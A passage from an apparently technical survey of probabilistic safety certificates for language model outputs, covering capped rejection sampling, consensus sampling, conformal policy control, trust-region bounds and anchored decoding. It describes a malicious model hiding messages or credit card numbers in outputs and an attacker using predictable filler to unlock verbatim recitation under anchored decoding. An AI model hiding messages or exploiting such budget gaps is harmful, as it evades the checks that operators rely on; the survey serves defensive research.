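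For the two-symbol models, ignoring the 1% of q's outputs with the highest ratios lowers the largest log-ratio at 1,000 symbols from 182 nats to 34.7. A 99% chance of acceptance then takes about 6 × 10^15 draws instead of 10^79, with a total error of about 2%. At 100 symbols, the number of draws falls from 83 million to 3,000. The number still grows exponentially with length, but because the required log-ratio is the mean plus a few standard deviations, the growth rate over long outputs approaches the KL rate of 0.020 nats per symbol instead of the maximum of 0.182.

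Block and Polyanskiy's general formula for KL divergence gives a much higher estimate of roughly e^(KL/ε) draws, or about e^1005 for a KL divergence of 20.1 nats and an error of 2%. They show that this is close to the best possible guarantee when only the KL divergence is known, since a small share of the target's outputs could have enormous log-ratios. An operator who has measured the log-ratios should use their percentiles instead. Flamich and Wells (2024), in *Some Notes on the Sample Complexity of Approximate Channel Simulation*, tighten the formula and note that the sampler needs exact values for both the divergence and the likelihood ratio.

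Approximating the target distribution is dangerous if the stronger model writes the drafts. An error of 2% in total variation can mean a harmful response in 2% of cases, even if the target distribution almost never produces one. Returning a random draft after the last rejection creates this risk. A capped system keeps its likelihood-ratio bound if it instead refuses whenever it reaches the cap without accepting a draft.

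### Consensus sampling

*Consensus sampling* uses a capped number of draws with several models, without knowing which of them are safe. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, designed it for harms that nobody can detect by reading the output, such as a hidden message or a carefully planted software vulnerability. The operator has J models and assumes that at least s of them are safe (s is a number of models here, not a surprisal). The system then takes these steps:

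1. Pick one of the J models at random and let it write a response y.
2. Have all J models compute the probability of y.
3. Accept y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest values divided by the average of all J.
4. After a rejection, start again. After N rejections, abstain.

Suppose two safe models assign probabilities of one in a million and three in a million to a response, while a malicious third model assigns it 0.5. The average of the two smallest values is two in a million, and the average of all three is about 0.167. The system accepts the response with a probability equal to the first average divided by the second, which is about 0.000012.

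In any one round, the probability of drawing y and accepting it is the average of all J values times the ratio in step 3. This leaves the average of the s smallest values. Let Z be the sum of that average over all possible outputs. Z is the acceptance rate, so the probability of abstaining is exactly (1 − Z)^N. Over N rounds, the probability of returning y is at most N times the average of its s smallest values. That average cannot exceed the average over any particular set of s models, including the safest ones. Adding up over a set U of unsafe outputs gives

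q(U | x) ≤ N · (average risk of the s safest models).

The likelihood-ratio bound has a budget of ln N, where N is the number of sampling attempts, so it does not depend on length. Length affects only Z, the probability that a single attempt produces an output. Kalai and colleagues prove that if more than half the models are safe, Z is at least the overlap of the safe models divided by s, the number of safe models. With two safe models out of three and an overlap of 0.2, Z is at least 0.1, so the system abstains with probability at most 0.9^N.

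There is also an upper limit on Z. If s is smaller than J, none of the s smallest probabilities exceeds the second largest, which is the smaller of the top two. Z is therefore at most the sum of the overlaps of all pairs of models. If every pair's overlap is at most e^(−CT), then

Z ≤ J(J − 1)/2 · e^(−CT), and the probability of abstaining is at least 1 − N · J(J − 1)/2 · e^(−CT).

With N fixed, nearly every long request ends in abstention. To keep the abstention rate steady, N has to grow like e^(CT), so the budget ln N grows in proportion to length again. For example, let the two-symbol models be the safe ones, and let the third model write only outputs that they almost never produce. Z is then half the overlap of the safe pair:

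| Symbols | Z | Abstention with N = 10 | Rounds to answer half of requests | Budget ln N (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 1% | 2 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 18% | 5 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.0007 | 99.3% | 960 | 6.9 |

At 1,000 symbols, the budget is still about a third of the 20.1 nats of KL divergence between the two safe models, because their overlap shrinks at the rate of the Chernoff information. Achieving this budget requires refusing half the requests and generating several hundred drafts per request.

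Kalai and colleagues prove that no method can match consensus sampling's worst-case risk factor while abstaining less often. A method that never abstains has a risk factor of at least 1/Z.

The experiments show that the algorithm works when overlap is high. In one experiment with 64-bit strings, one safe source was uniform and the other set each bit to 1 with probability 0.52, while an unsafe source hid a message of up to 16 bits. The safe sources often produced short messages by chance, and the system suppressed these less strongly than long ones. The two safe sources overlap by about 0.87 at 64 bits, but they would overlap by only 0.11 at 6,400 bits and by less than 0.000001 at 64,000.

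The other experiment used 30 image prompts and a source that hid credit card numbers in its images. None of the returned images contained a hidden number, and the abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. However, the two ordinary sources were the same model, Janus-Pro-7B, so their overlap was 1 for any number of image tokens. The result is therefore weak evidence about independently trained models.

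### A variant that never abstains

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes reliable consensus sampling, which always returns an answer. After N rejections, it takes up to s rejected drafts with the highest acceptance probabilities. For each of these drafts, it adds up the J − s largest model probabilities, then it returns the draft with the highest total.

The risk bound gains an extra term, (1 − Z)^N · ρ, where ρ is the probability that this final step returns something unsafe. The paper treats the term as negligible because (1 − Z)^N shrinks exponentially as N grows, but (1 − Z)^N is small only when N is large compared with 1/Z. In the 1,000-symbol example with ten rounds, (1 − Z)^N is 0.993, so the bound is almost entirely ρ, and the proof gives no useful limit on ρ.

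With N = 1, the algorithm returns its only draft whether or not that draft passes, so if one of three models always writes harmful responses, a third of the answers are harmful. In the paper's experiments, the algorithm was safer and more useful than ordinary consensus sampling, but the guarantee disappears for long responses, which use the fallback most often.

### Increasing the overlap

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that overlap may shrink exponentially as the output lengthens if the models were not designed for overlap. But they argue that small differences need not accumulate. If the first half of a text uses one punctuation convention, a good model will probably continue with it, even if it would not have chosen that convention itself. If the first symbol in the two-symbol example determined all the others, the overlap would be 0.9 at every length.

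The simplest suggested way to increase overlap is to ask for tightly specified answers, such as yes or no, a chemical formula or a fact. Another is to run one model under different system instructions, although copies of a model are also more likely to share a flaw.

A more ambitious proposal is to have the large models write short hints for a small, trusted model, which then writes the response. If every hint goes to the same small model, its probabilities cancel when the system compares the large models' probabilities of producing a given hint and response. The overlap of these pairs then equals the overlap of the hints alone, so it shrinks with the length of the hint, not the response. The small model must still be safe when it reads a hint from an untrusted source.

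Kalai and colleagues also describe a slack factor of 2^L, which multiplies the acceptance probability up to a maximum of 1. The risk bound becomes 2^L · N times the safest models' average risk. Running 2^L times as many rounds would give the same bound but take much longer. The slack saves computation, but a fixed L does not stop acceptance from falling exponentially as responses lengthen.

They also suggest sampling from the small model conditional on the output being in a set of good responses, such as valid proofs of a theorem. The small model would rarely write such a response, so plain rejection sampling would be slow. In a similar setting, *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) found that fewer than 1% of 500 attempts per benchmark satisfied the required grammar.

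### Training a model to write better drafts

*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) introduces GUARD, which reduces this compute by training a second model to write the drafts. Let a be the original model and g the same model conditional on its output passing a yes-or-no test. GUARD trains the second model, a′, to approximate g, then draws from a′ until an output passes. Training alone cannot guarantee that every output passes, because a fine-tuned model never gives a forbidden output a probability of exactly zero.

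Let g′ be the distribution of the accepted outputs and ν the acceptance rate of a′. Every passing output is 1/ν times as likely under g′ as under a′. Taking logarithms and averaging under g gives

KL(g ‖ a′) = KL(g ‖ g′) + ln(1/ν).

Neither term on the right can be negative, so ν is at least e^(−KL(g ‖ a′)). Training a′ closer to g therefore limits both the number of draws and the distortion of the accepted outputs.

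Kim and colleagues first asked Gemma-2B for 30-token texts containing the word "amazing". The original model succeeded once in about 435 draws, an acceptance rate of 0.0023. After training with 800,000 sampled texts, the rate was 0.416, or one success in 2.4 draws. This reduced the tokens generated per answer from about 13,000 to 72. After about 1,850 answers, the draws saved equal the 800,000 samples used in training. In a second test, a version of GPT-2 had to write very positive endings for stories with negative openings, and the acceptance rate rose from 0.005 to 0.306.

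Prompting Gemma to use the word raised acceptance as well, but the accepted texts were less varied and tended to use it near the beginning. The trained model's texts were much closer to the original model's texts that passed.

These results cannot be extrapolated directly to longer texts. A longer text has more chances to contain a required word, so acceptance may rise with length. But a test that any token can cause the text to fail, such as a grammar or a limit on the total log-ratio, usually becomes harder to pass as the text gets longer.

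GUARD's guarantee also covers only the yes-or-no test. A small KL divergence from g does not cap the probability of a rare harmful event. To get a likelihood-ratio bound as well, an operator can sample drafts from the trained model a′ and accept each draft y with probability min(1, e^c · p(y | x)/a′(y | x)), where p is the reference model. Each draw then adds at most e^c · p(y | x) to the served probability of y, however a′ was trained. Training a′ to be closer to p raises the acceptance rate.

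### What more computation buys

Once acceptance is low, doubling the number of draws allows only a fixed number of extra tokens at the same abstention rate. For the two-symbol models, each doubling adds about 137 symbols. For TinyComma and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose overlap averaged 0.60 per token, each doubling adds at most 8 tokens if the tokens are treated as independent, and 10,000 times as many draws would add at most about 106 tokens. A higher fixed threshold or a fixed slack factor also changes only the constant.

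Bringing the models closer together changes the exponent. If q gave A a probability of 0.55 instead of 0.6, the log-ratio would grow about a quarter as fast, and the overlap at 1,000 symbols would be 11% instead of 0.14%. Training the drafting model can have this effect if it reduces the divergence at each token, and so can replacing long responses with short hints. A threshold that grows with length also changes the exponent, but it uses more budget on every token. Checking the response block by block avoids discarding a whole draft because of one bad passage, but the blocks' budgets then add up.

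## Carrying a measured risk from one model to another

The certificates so far use the reference model's probability of harm. Often an operator has instead measured how often one model's outputs were harmful, and plans to serve a different model. The new model may be a policy optimized beyond the safe one, or the tested model running on software that computes slightly different probabilities. In both cases, the measurement applies to the new model only to the extent that the two models assign similar probabilities to whole outputs, and that similarity decreases as outputs get longer.

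### Reweighting the safe policy's data

Let p be the safe policy, m the new one, and ℓ(y) the harm in an output y, for example 1 if it is harmful and 0 if not. *Importance weighting* estimates the average harm under m from outputs that p wrote:

E_m[ℓ(y)] = Σ m(y) · ℓ(y) = Σ p(y) · [m(y)/p(y)] · ℓ(y) = E_p[e^(R_T) · ℓ(y)].

Each output's weight is its likelihood ratio, so an output that m generates three times as often as p does has a weight of 3. The identity is exact at every length, and the weights always average 1 under p. But as outputs get longer, that average comes to depend on outputs that p almost never generates.

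In the two-symbol example, let p be the fair-coin model and m the model that gives A a probability of 0.6. Half of p's outputs of 1,000 symbols have a weight below about one in 700 million. In a sample of 10,000 such outputs from p, the one with the most As typically has about 560 As and a weight of about 50. The 100 outputs with the most As account for more than 99% of the total weight, and the average weight is near 0.01 instead of 1. Only about 0.5% of m's outputs have 560 As or fewer, so the sample contains almost no information about what m usually writes.

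The resulting error is usually an underestimate of the risk. If the harm occurs in outputs that m tends to produce and p does not, the sample contains none of them and the estimate is zero.

### The sample size

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that the number of samples needed is roughly e^KL, where KL is the divergence of m from p. More precisely, if s is the typical spread of the log-ratio under m, then e^(KL + O(s)) samples are enough and e^(KL − O(s)) are too few. One of their examples uses binomial distributions, which covers the two-symbol models:

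| Symbols | KL (nats) | Median weight under p | Samples, e^KL | Samples suggested by the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 0.13 | 7.5 | 50 |
| 500 | 10.1 | 0.00004 | 24,000 | 330 million |
| 1,000 | 20.1 | 10^−9 | 560 million | 10^17 |

The last column comes from the usual textbook method, which chooses a sample size that makes the variance of the estimate small. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that this method needs far more samples because the variance depends on squared weights, so a few enormous weights dominate it, while KL divergence averages the logarithms of the weights. Estimating the variance from the sample is no safer, because the sample variance is small until the large weights appear, which makes a wrong estimate look precise.

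The spread of the log-ratio matters as well as its mean. At 1,000 symbols the standard deviation is 6.3 nats, which is a factor of about 500 in the weight in either direction. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) shows that the estimate converges if and only if the number of samples becomes much larger than the weights of nearly all outputs from m. In the example, e^KL samples are too few, because about half of m's outputs have weights above e^KL. To exceed the weights of 99% of outputs, the number of samples must be above e^34.7, or about 10^15. An operator can check the condition by drawing outputs from m offline and computing their log-ratios, without labeling any of them for harm.

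A common variant divides by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of samples. This makes the weights add up to 1 but does not add the outputs missing from the sample. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that with too few samples, some event that is rare under m almost always gets an estimated probability of 1. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) derives minimum sample sizes from several other divergences. KL divergence gives sharper limits than total variation distance, which cannot exceed 1 however far apart the models are.

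Real models would require impractically many samples. The 171.3 nats between TinyComma and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would require about 10^74. A million samples correspond to 13.8 nats, which that pair reaches in 16 tokens. Even the closest pair that Vijayavallabh measured, at 0.303 nats per token, reaches 13.8 nats in 46 tokens.

### Rare harms need more

An estimate of a rare harm has to be accurate relative to the harm's own probability. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that the number of samples needed then depends on the divergence between m's harmful outputs and p, which can be much larger than the divergence between the two models. Beh and colleagues prove that this divergence is at least S, the harm's surprisal under p, the model that supplies the samples. The operator therefore needs at least on the order of e^S samples, about as many as p takes to produce the harm once.

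The safe policy p is a poor source of data about harms it avoids. Suppose p produces a certain harm once in a million responses, and the model under study, m, produces it once in a hundred. Sampling m directly would reveal the problem within a few hundred responses, while reweighting p's outputs would take well over a million. Reweighting works better when the samples come from a model that produces the harm more often than the one under study.

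When a grader can judge text offline, an operator should sample the new model and grade its outputs. Data from the safe model is useful when trying the new one could cause harm, or when only real use reveals the outcome, as in a laboratory experiment on a proposed molecule.

### Conformal policy control

Conformal policy control, the method by Prinster and colleagues, is designed for such cases. Instead of estimating the risk of a fixed new policy, it looks for the most aggressive capped version of that policy whose risk the safe policy's data can still vouch for. In its simplest form, with one round of data, it works as follows:

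1. Collect n outputs from the safe policy and record each one's loss ℓ_i, a number between 0 and B. Choose a tolerance α for the average loss.
2. Take the smallest value of β on a grid. Cap m(y) at β · p(y) for every output and renormalize, which gives a candidate policy q_β.
3. Give each recorded output the weight w_i = q_β(y_i)/p(y_i). Let w_max be the largest weight that any output could have.
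4. Compute the weighted risk, counting the next, unseen output as if it had the largest weight and the worst loss:

(Σ w_i · ℓ_i + w_max · B) / (Σ w_i + w_max).

5. If the result is at most α, move to the next larger β. At the first β for which it exceeds α, stop and serve the last candidate that passed.

At the smallest β, the cap applies to every output, so renormalizing gives back the safe policy. Larger values bring the result closer to the new policy. The search starts at the smallest β and moves up because the risk can rise and fall as β grows. A search that moved down from the largest β could stop at a value whose risk estimate was low by luck. The same problem arises when an operator estimates the risk of many policies and picks the least conservative one that looks safe, since this favors estimates that are too low.

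The guarantee is

average loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

where ε measures stability. It is the average relative change in the chosen β when one calibration output replaces another. With B = 1 and a tolerance of 0.05, an ε of 0.01 raises the bound to about 0.06, and an ε of 0.1 raises it to 0.145. Capping the likelihood ratio helps to keep the effect of instability small, because changing β by 1% changes no output's probability by more than about 1%.

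The theorem assumes exact weights. With several rounds of data, computing them requires summing over every ordering of the data, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them by treating the past policies as a single mixture. They also estimate w_max from a sample, which may not include the true maximum.

The guarantee is also an average over prompts and possible calibration sets. It allows a policy that is harmless on 95% of prompts and always harmful on the other 5%. A max-divergence certificate, by contrast, can cover every prompt. Prinster and colleagues note that an average suits decisions about whether to deploy a policy across a population, and that a change in the mix of prompts may require recalibration.

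Changing the dataset can cause related methods to exceed their risk targets. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) calibrated a threshold below which a language model abstains, then applied it to a different dataset. The risk exceeded its target in 14 of 16 such transfers. These were hard cases, because the models' risk without abstention was already above the target. The method also filtered answers instead of capping a policy.

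### Why long outputs lead back to the safe policy

The worst-case term limits how far the served policy can move, even if every calibration output was harmless. With all ℓ_i equal to zero, a candidate passes only if

w_max · B / (Σ w_i + w_max) ≤ α, which means w_max ≤ α/(B − α) · Σ w_i.

The weights average 1 under p, so their sum is about n. And w_max is the largest ratio between the served policy and the safe one, so its logarithm is the budget K in max-divergence. Therefore, approximately,

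K ≤ ln[nα/(B − α)].

This limit does not depend on output length. With 1,000 calibration outputs, a tolerance of 0.05 and B = 1, no output can be more than about 53 times as likely under the served policy as under the safe policy, which is a log-ratio of about 4 nats for the whole output. The new policy's log-ratio to the safe policy keeps growing with length, so the served policy resembles the new policy less and less as outputs get longer.

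In the two-symbol example, 98% of the new policy's outputs of 1,000 symbols contain at least 570 As. The safe policy writes such an output about 5.5 times in a million, so the served policy can do so at most 0.03% of the time. The safe policy could plausibly have written nearly all of the served policy's outputs. For TinyComma and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, average text reaches the 4-nat limit in five tokens.

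More calibration data helps only logarithmically. Ten times as many labeled outputs allow 2.3 nats more divergence, which is about 114 more symbols in the two-symbol example and fewer than three more tokens for the Llama pair. The limit is stricter for rare harms. For a tolerance of one in a million, the operator needs about a million harmless outputs before the test will pass even the safe policy.

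Long outputs can also make the choice of β less stable. With the settings above and outputs of 1,000 symbols, replacing one calibration output above the cap with one far below it changes β by about 13%. If the average change were that large, it would add 0.12 to the tolerance of 0.05.

Repeated calibration partly solves this problem. Prinster and colleagues let the operator collect new data from each capped policy and use it to calibrate the next, so the policy can move a few nats further each round. At this pace, covering the 171 nats between TinyComma and Llama would still take dozens of rounds of 1,000 labeled outputs each, and the policy's total budget relative to the original safe policy would keep growing.

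### The 32-token experiment

Prinster and colleagues tested the method on sequences scored by an *Ehrlich function*, a synthetic test problem that imitates the search for useful biological molecules. Each sequence had 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 32. The function classes some sequences as infeasible and scores the others by how well they match four hidden patterns of four tokens each. The safe policy was Pythia 14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, fine-tuned on improvements that a genetic algorithm had found. In each later round, the team sampled sequences, scored them and trained the model to prefer the better ones.

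Without control, the share of infeasible sequences quickly rose above 80%. Conformal policy control kept that share in line with the chosen tolerance, and scores still improved. Moderate control, with a tolerance above 0.6, slightly outperformed the uncontrolled policy, probably because it wasted fewer evaluations on infeasible sequences.

This experiment is good evidence that the calibration works on short sequences when the failure is common and easy to check, but it does not test the limit derived above. A tolerance of 0.6 allows a largest weight of about 1.5n, nearly 30 times the limit at a tolerance of 0.05, and log-ratios have little room to accumulate over 32 tokens. So the experiment does not show how much of an optimized policy would remain over hundreds of tokens, with a full vocabulary and a tolerance suited to serious harm. The paper's medical question-answering experiment uses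 a large language model's responses, but it removes doubtful claims from finished answers and does not cap a likelihood ratio.

### Small differences between the tested and the served model

An operator who never changes the model can still serve a different distribution from the one tested. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes three causes of such a mismatch in reinforcement learning, where one program generates text and another uses it to train the model. Testing and serving with different software or different versions of the weights could create the same mismatch.

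- **Numerics.** Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Programs built for fast generation and programs built for training use different orders and different precision.
- **Expert routing.** A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. A tiny rounding difference can change which ones it picks. In an example by Li and colleagues, a token's probability changes from 0.9 to 0.001, a ratio of 900 or 6.8 nats.
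- **Stale weights.** The program that generates text may still be using an earlier version of the model.

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared a training program and a generation program running Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with identical parameters. The probability ratios between the two programs varied widely for improbable tokens, while the total variation distance between their next-token distributions was much steadier.

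When two models are this close, total variation distance gives a simple additive bound. Let p be the tested distribution and q the served one. For any event E,

q(E) − p(E) = Σ_{y in E} [q(y) − p(y)] ≤ Σ_{y: q(y) > p(y)} [q(y) − p(y)] = TV(q, p).

The inequality holds because dropping the outputs with negative differences, and including all those with positive ones, can only raise the sum. The same limit applies to the average of any harm score between 0 and 1. Pinsker's inequality then bounds the total variation distance by √(KL/2). By the chain rule, the KL divergence of the whole output is at most T · d if the average divergence per token is at most d. Together,

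change in harm ≤ TV(q, p) ≤ √(T · d / 2).

With d = 10^−4 nats per token:

| Tokens | Total KL (nats) | Largest change in the probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 4,096 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| 20,000 | 2.00 | 1 (vacuous) |

The bound grows only with the square root of length, but it is weak to begin with. If tests of 4,096-token outputs found harm in 1% of responses, the bound would still allow harm in up to 46% of the served model's responses. Guaranteeing that the probability of harm changes by at most 0.001 at that length would require a per-token divergence of about 5 × 10^−10 nats.

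Small per-token differences between two models can add up over a long output, so the bound's growth with length is not only a weakness in the proof. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 50.7% of the time differ by 10^−4 nats per flip. Over 4,096 flips, the probability of more than 2,062 heads is about 33% for the fair coin and 67% for the other. Few harms resemble a count of thousands of small choices, but the additive bound has to hold even for the event whose probability differs most between the models.

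When differences are rare but large, adding up the total variation distances of the individual tokens, averaged over contexts, gives a tighter bound than Pinsker's inequality. Suppose that routing causes the jump from 0.9 to 0.001 at one token in a million and the models otherwise agree. Over 4,096 tokens, the sum limits the change in the probability of harm to 0.4 percentage points, whereas Pinsker's inequality limits it to 11. Pinsker's inequality is better for the two coins, because their distances add up to 29, which is uninformative as a limit on a change that cannot exceed 1.

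The additive bound is also a poor choice for harms that the tested model almost never produces. For an event that it produces once in a trillion responses, the additive bound, from Pinsker's inequality, permits a probability of 45% at 0.41 nats, while the KL bound from the vacuity test permits about 1.8%. Both are too high for a serious harm. Neither bound is needed if the safety tests are run on the exact software, precision and weights that users will receive.

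### Trust-region bounds

Researchers in reinforcement learning have studied the same mismatch because it can make training fail. A *trust region* is a limit on how far an update may move a model from the policy that generated its training data. In theory, an update within this limit can be guaranteed to improve the average reward.

Let ρ_t be the new policy's probability for token t divided by the old policy's, and let R be the reward of an output, between 0 and 1. The true change in average reward is E[R · (ρ_1 · … · ρ_T − 1)], an importance-weighted average over the old policy's outputs. Training algorithms avoid the product by using a sum instead. The resulting estimate, E[R · ((ρ_1 − 1) + … + (ρ_T − 1))], is called the *surrogate*. If each of 100 tokens has a ratio of 1.01, the product minus 1 is 1.70 but the sum is 1.00. The trust-region bounds limit the average error from this substitution.

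At each position, the classical bound multiplies how much the new policy changes the choice of token by how much the preceding text has already drifted. The drift can grow in proportion to position, so the sum over an output of T tokens grows as T². Li and colleagues use Pinsker's inequality to bound the drift by a term that grows with the square root of position, which reduces the total to T^1.5. Their mixed bound limits the drift at every position by the divergence of the whole output, so the total grows as T.

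They compare the bounds at 4,096 tokens, assuming a largest per-token KL divergence of 10^−4 nats and a total KL divergence of 0.01. The tighter values also assume a total variation distance of at most 0.005 per token and 0.05 for the whole output. The last column extends the formulas for the tighter values to other lengths:

| Bound | Growth | From KL alone | With total variation | Reaches 1 at |
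|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | T² | 1,677 | 839 | 142 tokens |
| Pinsker-marginal | T^1.5 | 35.0 | 24.7 | about 480 tokens |
| Mixed | T | 8.2 | 4.1 | 1,000 tokens |

Li and colleagues call the classical value vacuous because it exceeds 1, the largest possible reward. By that standard every value in the table is vacuous, including the 4.1 that they present as a 409-fold improvement. The mixed bound also grows linearly only if the total divergence stays fixed as outputs lengthen. If every token diverged by the permitted 10^−4 nats, the total would be 0.41 instead of 0.01, and the mixed bound from KL alone would be 52.

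To enforce the limit on divergence, Li and colleagues propose excluding a whole output from training if any of its tokens exceeds the limit. Longer outputs are more likely to contain such a token. If one token in 10,000 exceeds the limit, 66% of outputs pass at 4,096 tokens but only 14% at 20,000. The paper offers length-neutral variants with weaker guarantees. The original guarantee also requires the limit to hold in every context the model could reach, in which case no output would be excluded. A high pass rate is evidence that this condition holds, but not proof.

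In experiments with Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems, the method kept training stable where the usual algorithm did not. One successful version allowed 0.05 nats per token, 500 times the value in the table. With that limit, 4,096 tokens and the table's total KL divergence, the mixed bound would be about 183, so the theory does not explain why this version worked.

Two later papers refine the analysis. Qi and colleagues prove one bound that grows as T(T − 1) times the squared maximum of the per-token total variation distance, and another equal to four times the sum of the average distances. The second is tighter for long responses, but at 4,096 tokens it falls below 1 only if the average distance is below 0.00006 per token. Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show that early deviations matter most because they change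 the context for all later tokens. Their method sets a stricter per-token limit near the start and also limits the average divergence of every prefix. Halving that average relative to the per-token limit halves the bound, but the bound still grows as T², so a response 41% longer cancels the reduction. Both methods improved training in the papers' experiments.

### Training error and harm

These bounds apply to the gap between the surrogate and the true change in reward. The experiments above rewarded the model for solving mathematics problems, so even a proof that the reward will rise does not limit how often the model produces something dangerous.

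Replacing the reward with a harm score would make the theorems relevant, but they would bound only the error in a first-order forecast of harm. Total variation distance is the right measure to use because it bounds the change in harm directly. With the values that Li and colleagues assume, it limits the change in any event's probability to at most 0.05, which is far more useful than an error bound of 4.1.

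The two aims also require attention to different tokens. Qi and colleagues criticize PPO, the standard training algorithm, for reacting strongly when a token's probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001 and hardly at all when another's falls from 0.99 to 0.80. The second change moves far more probability and is more likely to destabilize training. For a rare harm, the first change can matter more, because if that token begins a dangerous passage, the passage becomes 100 times as likely. This change barely counts toward a total variation limit, but a limit on the likelihood ratio at each token would restrict it.

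## Limiting the departure at each token

Some methods limit how far the served distribution can depart from the reference model at each token. They act during generation, so they don't reject finished drafts. The main example is anchored decoding, by He and colleagues, which shifts toward the reference model whenever the stronger model would exceed the allowed departure.

### Earlier blends

The smaller-probability rule described earlier is the max-divergence version of CP-Δ, an algorithm by Vyas and colleagues for two models trained on separate halves of the data. The KL version takes the geometric mean of the two models' probabilities for each output, then rescales the results to sum to one. In one example, each model recites its own protected work half the time and otherwise draws from a distribution that both models share. Neither model ever produces the other's work, so both versions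 give the two works zero probability and return the shared distribution.

The KL version's budget grows with length, like the others. For T independent tokens, it is at most 2T · ln(1/B), where B is again the sum of √(p · q) over the vocabulary. In the two-symbol example, this upper bound is 10 nats at 1,000 symbols.

Rescaling probabilities over all possible outputs is impractical for a language model, so later methods work one token at a time. CP-Fuse, by Abad and colleagues, keeps a running log-ratio between the text so far and each of its two models, and chooses the next-token distribution that minimizes the larger of the two. If the text has followed one model closely, the next token moves toward the other. CP-Fuse assumes that no protected work appears in both training sets, and it has no budget for the operator to set.

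### The blend

Anchored decoding does have such a setting, k, the number of nats it allows per token. Write p_t for the reference model's next-token distribution at step t, m_t for the stronger model's and A_t for the current allowance. The method looks for the distribution q_t that is closest to m_t while satisfying

KL(q_t ‖ p_t) ≤ A_t.

He and colleagues prove that the solution is a weighted geometric mean:

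q_t(v) = p_t(v)^(1−θ) · m_t(v)^θ / Z_t,

where Z_t makes the probabilities sum to 1. The weight θ lies between 0, which gives the reference model, and 1, which gives the stronger model. The geometric mean comes from minimizing KL(q_t ‖ m_t) + λ · KL(q_t ‖ p_t), where λ is the price of departing from the reference model. Setting the derivative for each token to zero makes ln q_t a weighted average of ln m_t and ln p_t, plus a constant. A numerical search finds the largest θ that fits the allowance.

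Suppose the stronger model has memorized a passage and gives its next word a probability of 0.99, while the reference model gives that word 0.05. If we treat all other words as one alternative, the stronger model's distribution departs from the reference model's by 2.9 nats. With an allowance of 0.5 nats, θ is 0.32 and the memorized word has a probability of 0.38.

### Saving and debt

A fixed allowance wastes budget wherever the models agree. Anchored decoding carries the unused part forward. It also starts in debt when the prompt looks memorized. The loop is:

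1. Before generating, compute the log-ratio of the stronger model to the reference model for every token in the prompt. The debt D is the average of the five largest values, counting negative ones as zero.
2. At step t, compute both models' next-token distributions.
3. Set the allowance to A_t = max(0, kt − D − (d_1 + … + d_{t−1})), where d_i is the KL divergence of q_i from p_i at an earlier step.
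4. Find the blend q_t. If the allowance is zero, use the reference model. If the stronger model fits within the allowance, use it unchanged.
5. Draw a token from q_t, record d_t and continue until the end marker or the length cap.

With k = 0.5 and no debt, if the first three tokens use 0.1, 0 and 0.2 nats, the fourth can use up to 1.7 nats. With k = 0.5 and a debt of 8 nats, the reference model alone generates the first 16 tokens. With k = 5, the same debt affects only the first two tokens.

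The debt exists because copying tends to begin early in a response, and because a prompt from a famous book often contains words to which the stronger model assigns a much higher probability than the reference model does. The debt can only reduce the allowance, so the guarantee still holds.

### Why the steps add up to the budget

After step t, the total spent is at most max(0, kt − D). Suppose this was true after the previous step. If A_t is zero, the reference model writes the token, d_t is zero and the total does not change. If A_t is positive, d_t is at most A_t, so adding it brings the total to at most kt − D. The claim therefore holds at every step, and for every output of at most T tokens

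d_1 + … + d_T ≤ max(0, kT − D) ≤ kT = K.

By the chain rule, the KL divergence of the served distribution from the reference model is the average of this sum over the served outputs, so it is also at most K. The proof does not assume independence and holds for every prompt. The budget is proportional to the length cap.

### What the step limits add

The total K understates the protection that a limit on each step provides. Suppose a passage has 50 tokens, each with a probability of 0.05 under the reference model, so its surprisal is 150 nats. A limit of 0.5 nats per step totals 25 nats. A system bound only by that total could recite the passage in 17% of responses and follow the reference model in the rest.

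The limit on each token rules out this strategy. Each token of the passage has a probability of at most 0.38 in its context, so the whole 50-token passage has a probability of at most 0.38^50, or about 10^−21, from any given starting point. A longer response gives the passage more places to start but does not raise the limit on its probability at each one.

Carrying unused allowance forward weakens the protection. If the two models agree exactly for 250 tokens, anchored decoding with k = 0.5 accumulates 125 nats of allowance and gains another 25 during the passage. Imitating the stronger model throughout the passage uses 146 nats, so the system can recite it without restriction. Ordinary text leaves little unused allowance at this setting, but an attacker could first ask for predictable filler, such as a long run of consecutive numbers. A longer length cap leaves room for more filler. Limits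 on every window of text address this problem.

### Six pairs of models

He and colleagues combined three stronger models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 4 Scout) with two reference models (TinyComma 1.8B and Comma 7B). Only TinyComma and Llama 3.1 70B share a vocabulary. For the other five pairs, the team converted each model's token probabilities into next-byte probabilities and blended those. Responses could be up to 200 tokens or 800 bytes long. A budget of k nats per byte therefore gives a total of 800 × k nats, four times the total from k nats per token.

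The prompts were requests for biographies and excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels. Six measures of copying compared the output with the true continuation, for example by the longest run of words they shared. The copying gap is the difference between the stronger model's score and the reference model's. A language model rated fluency from 1 to 5, and factuality was the share of claims in the biographies that web searches supported.

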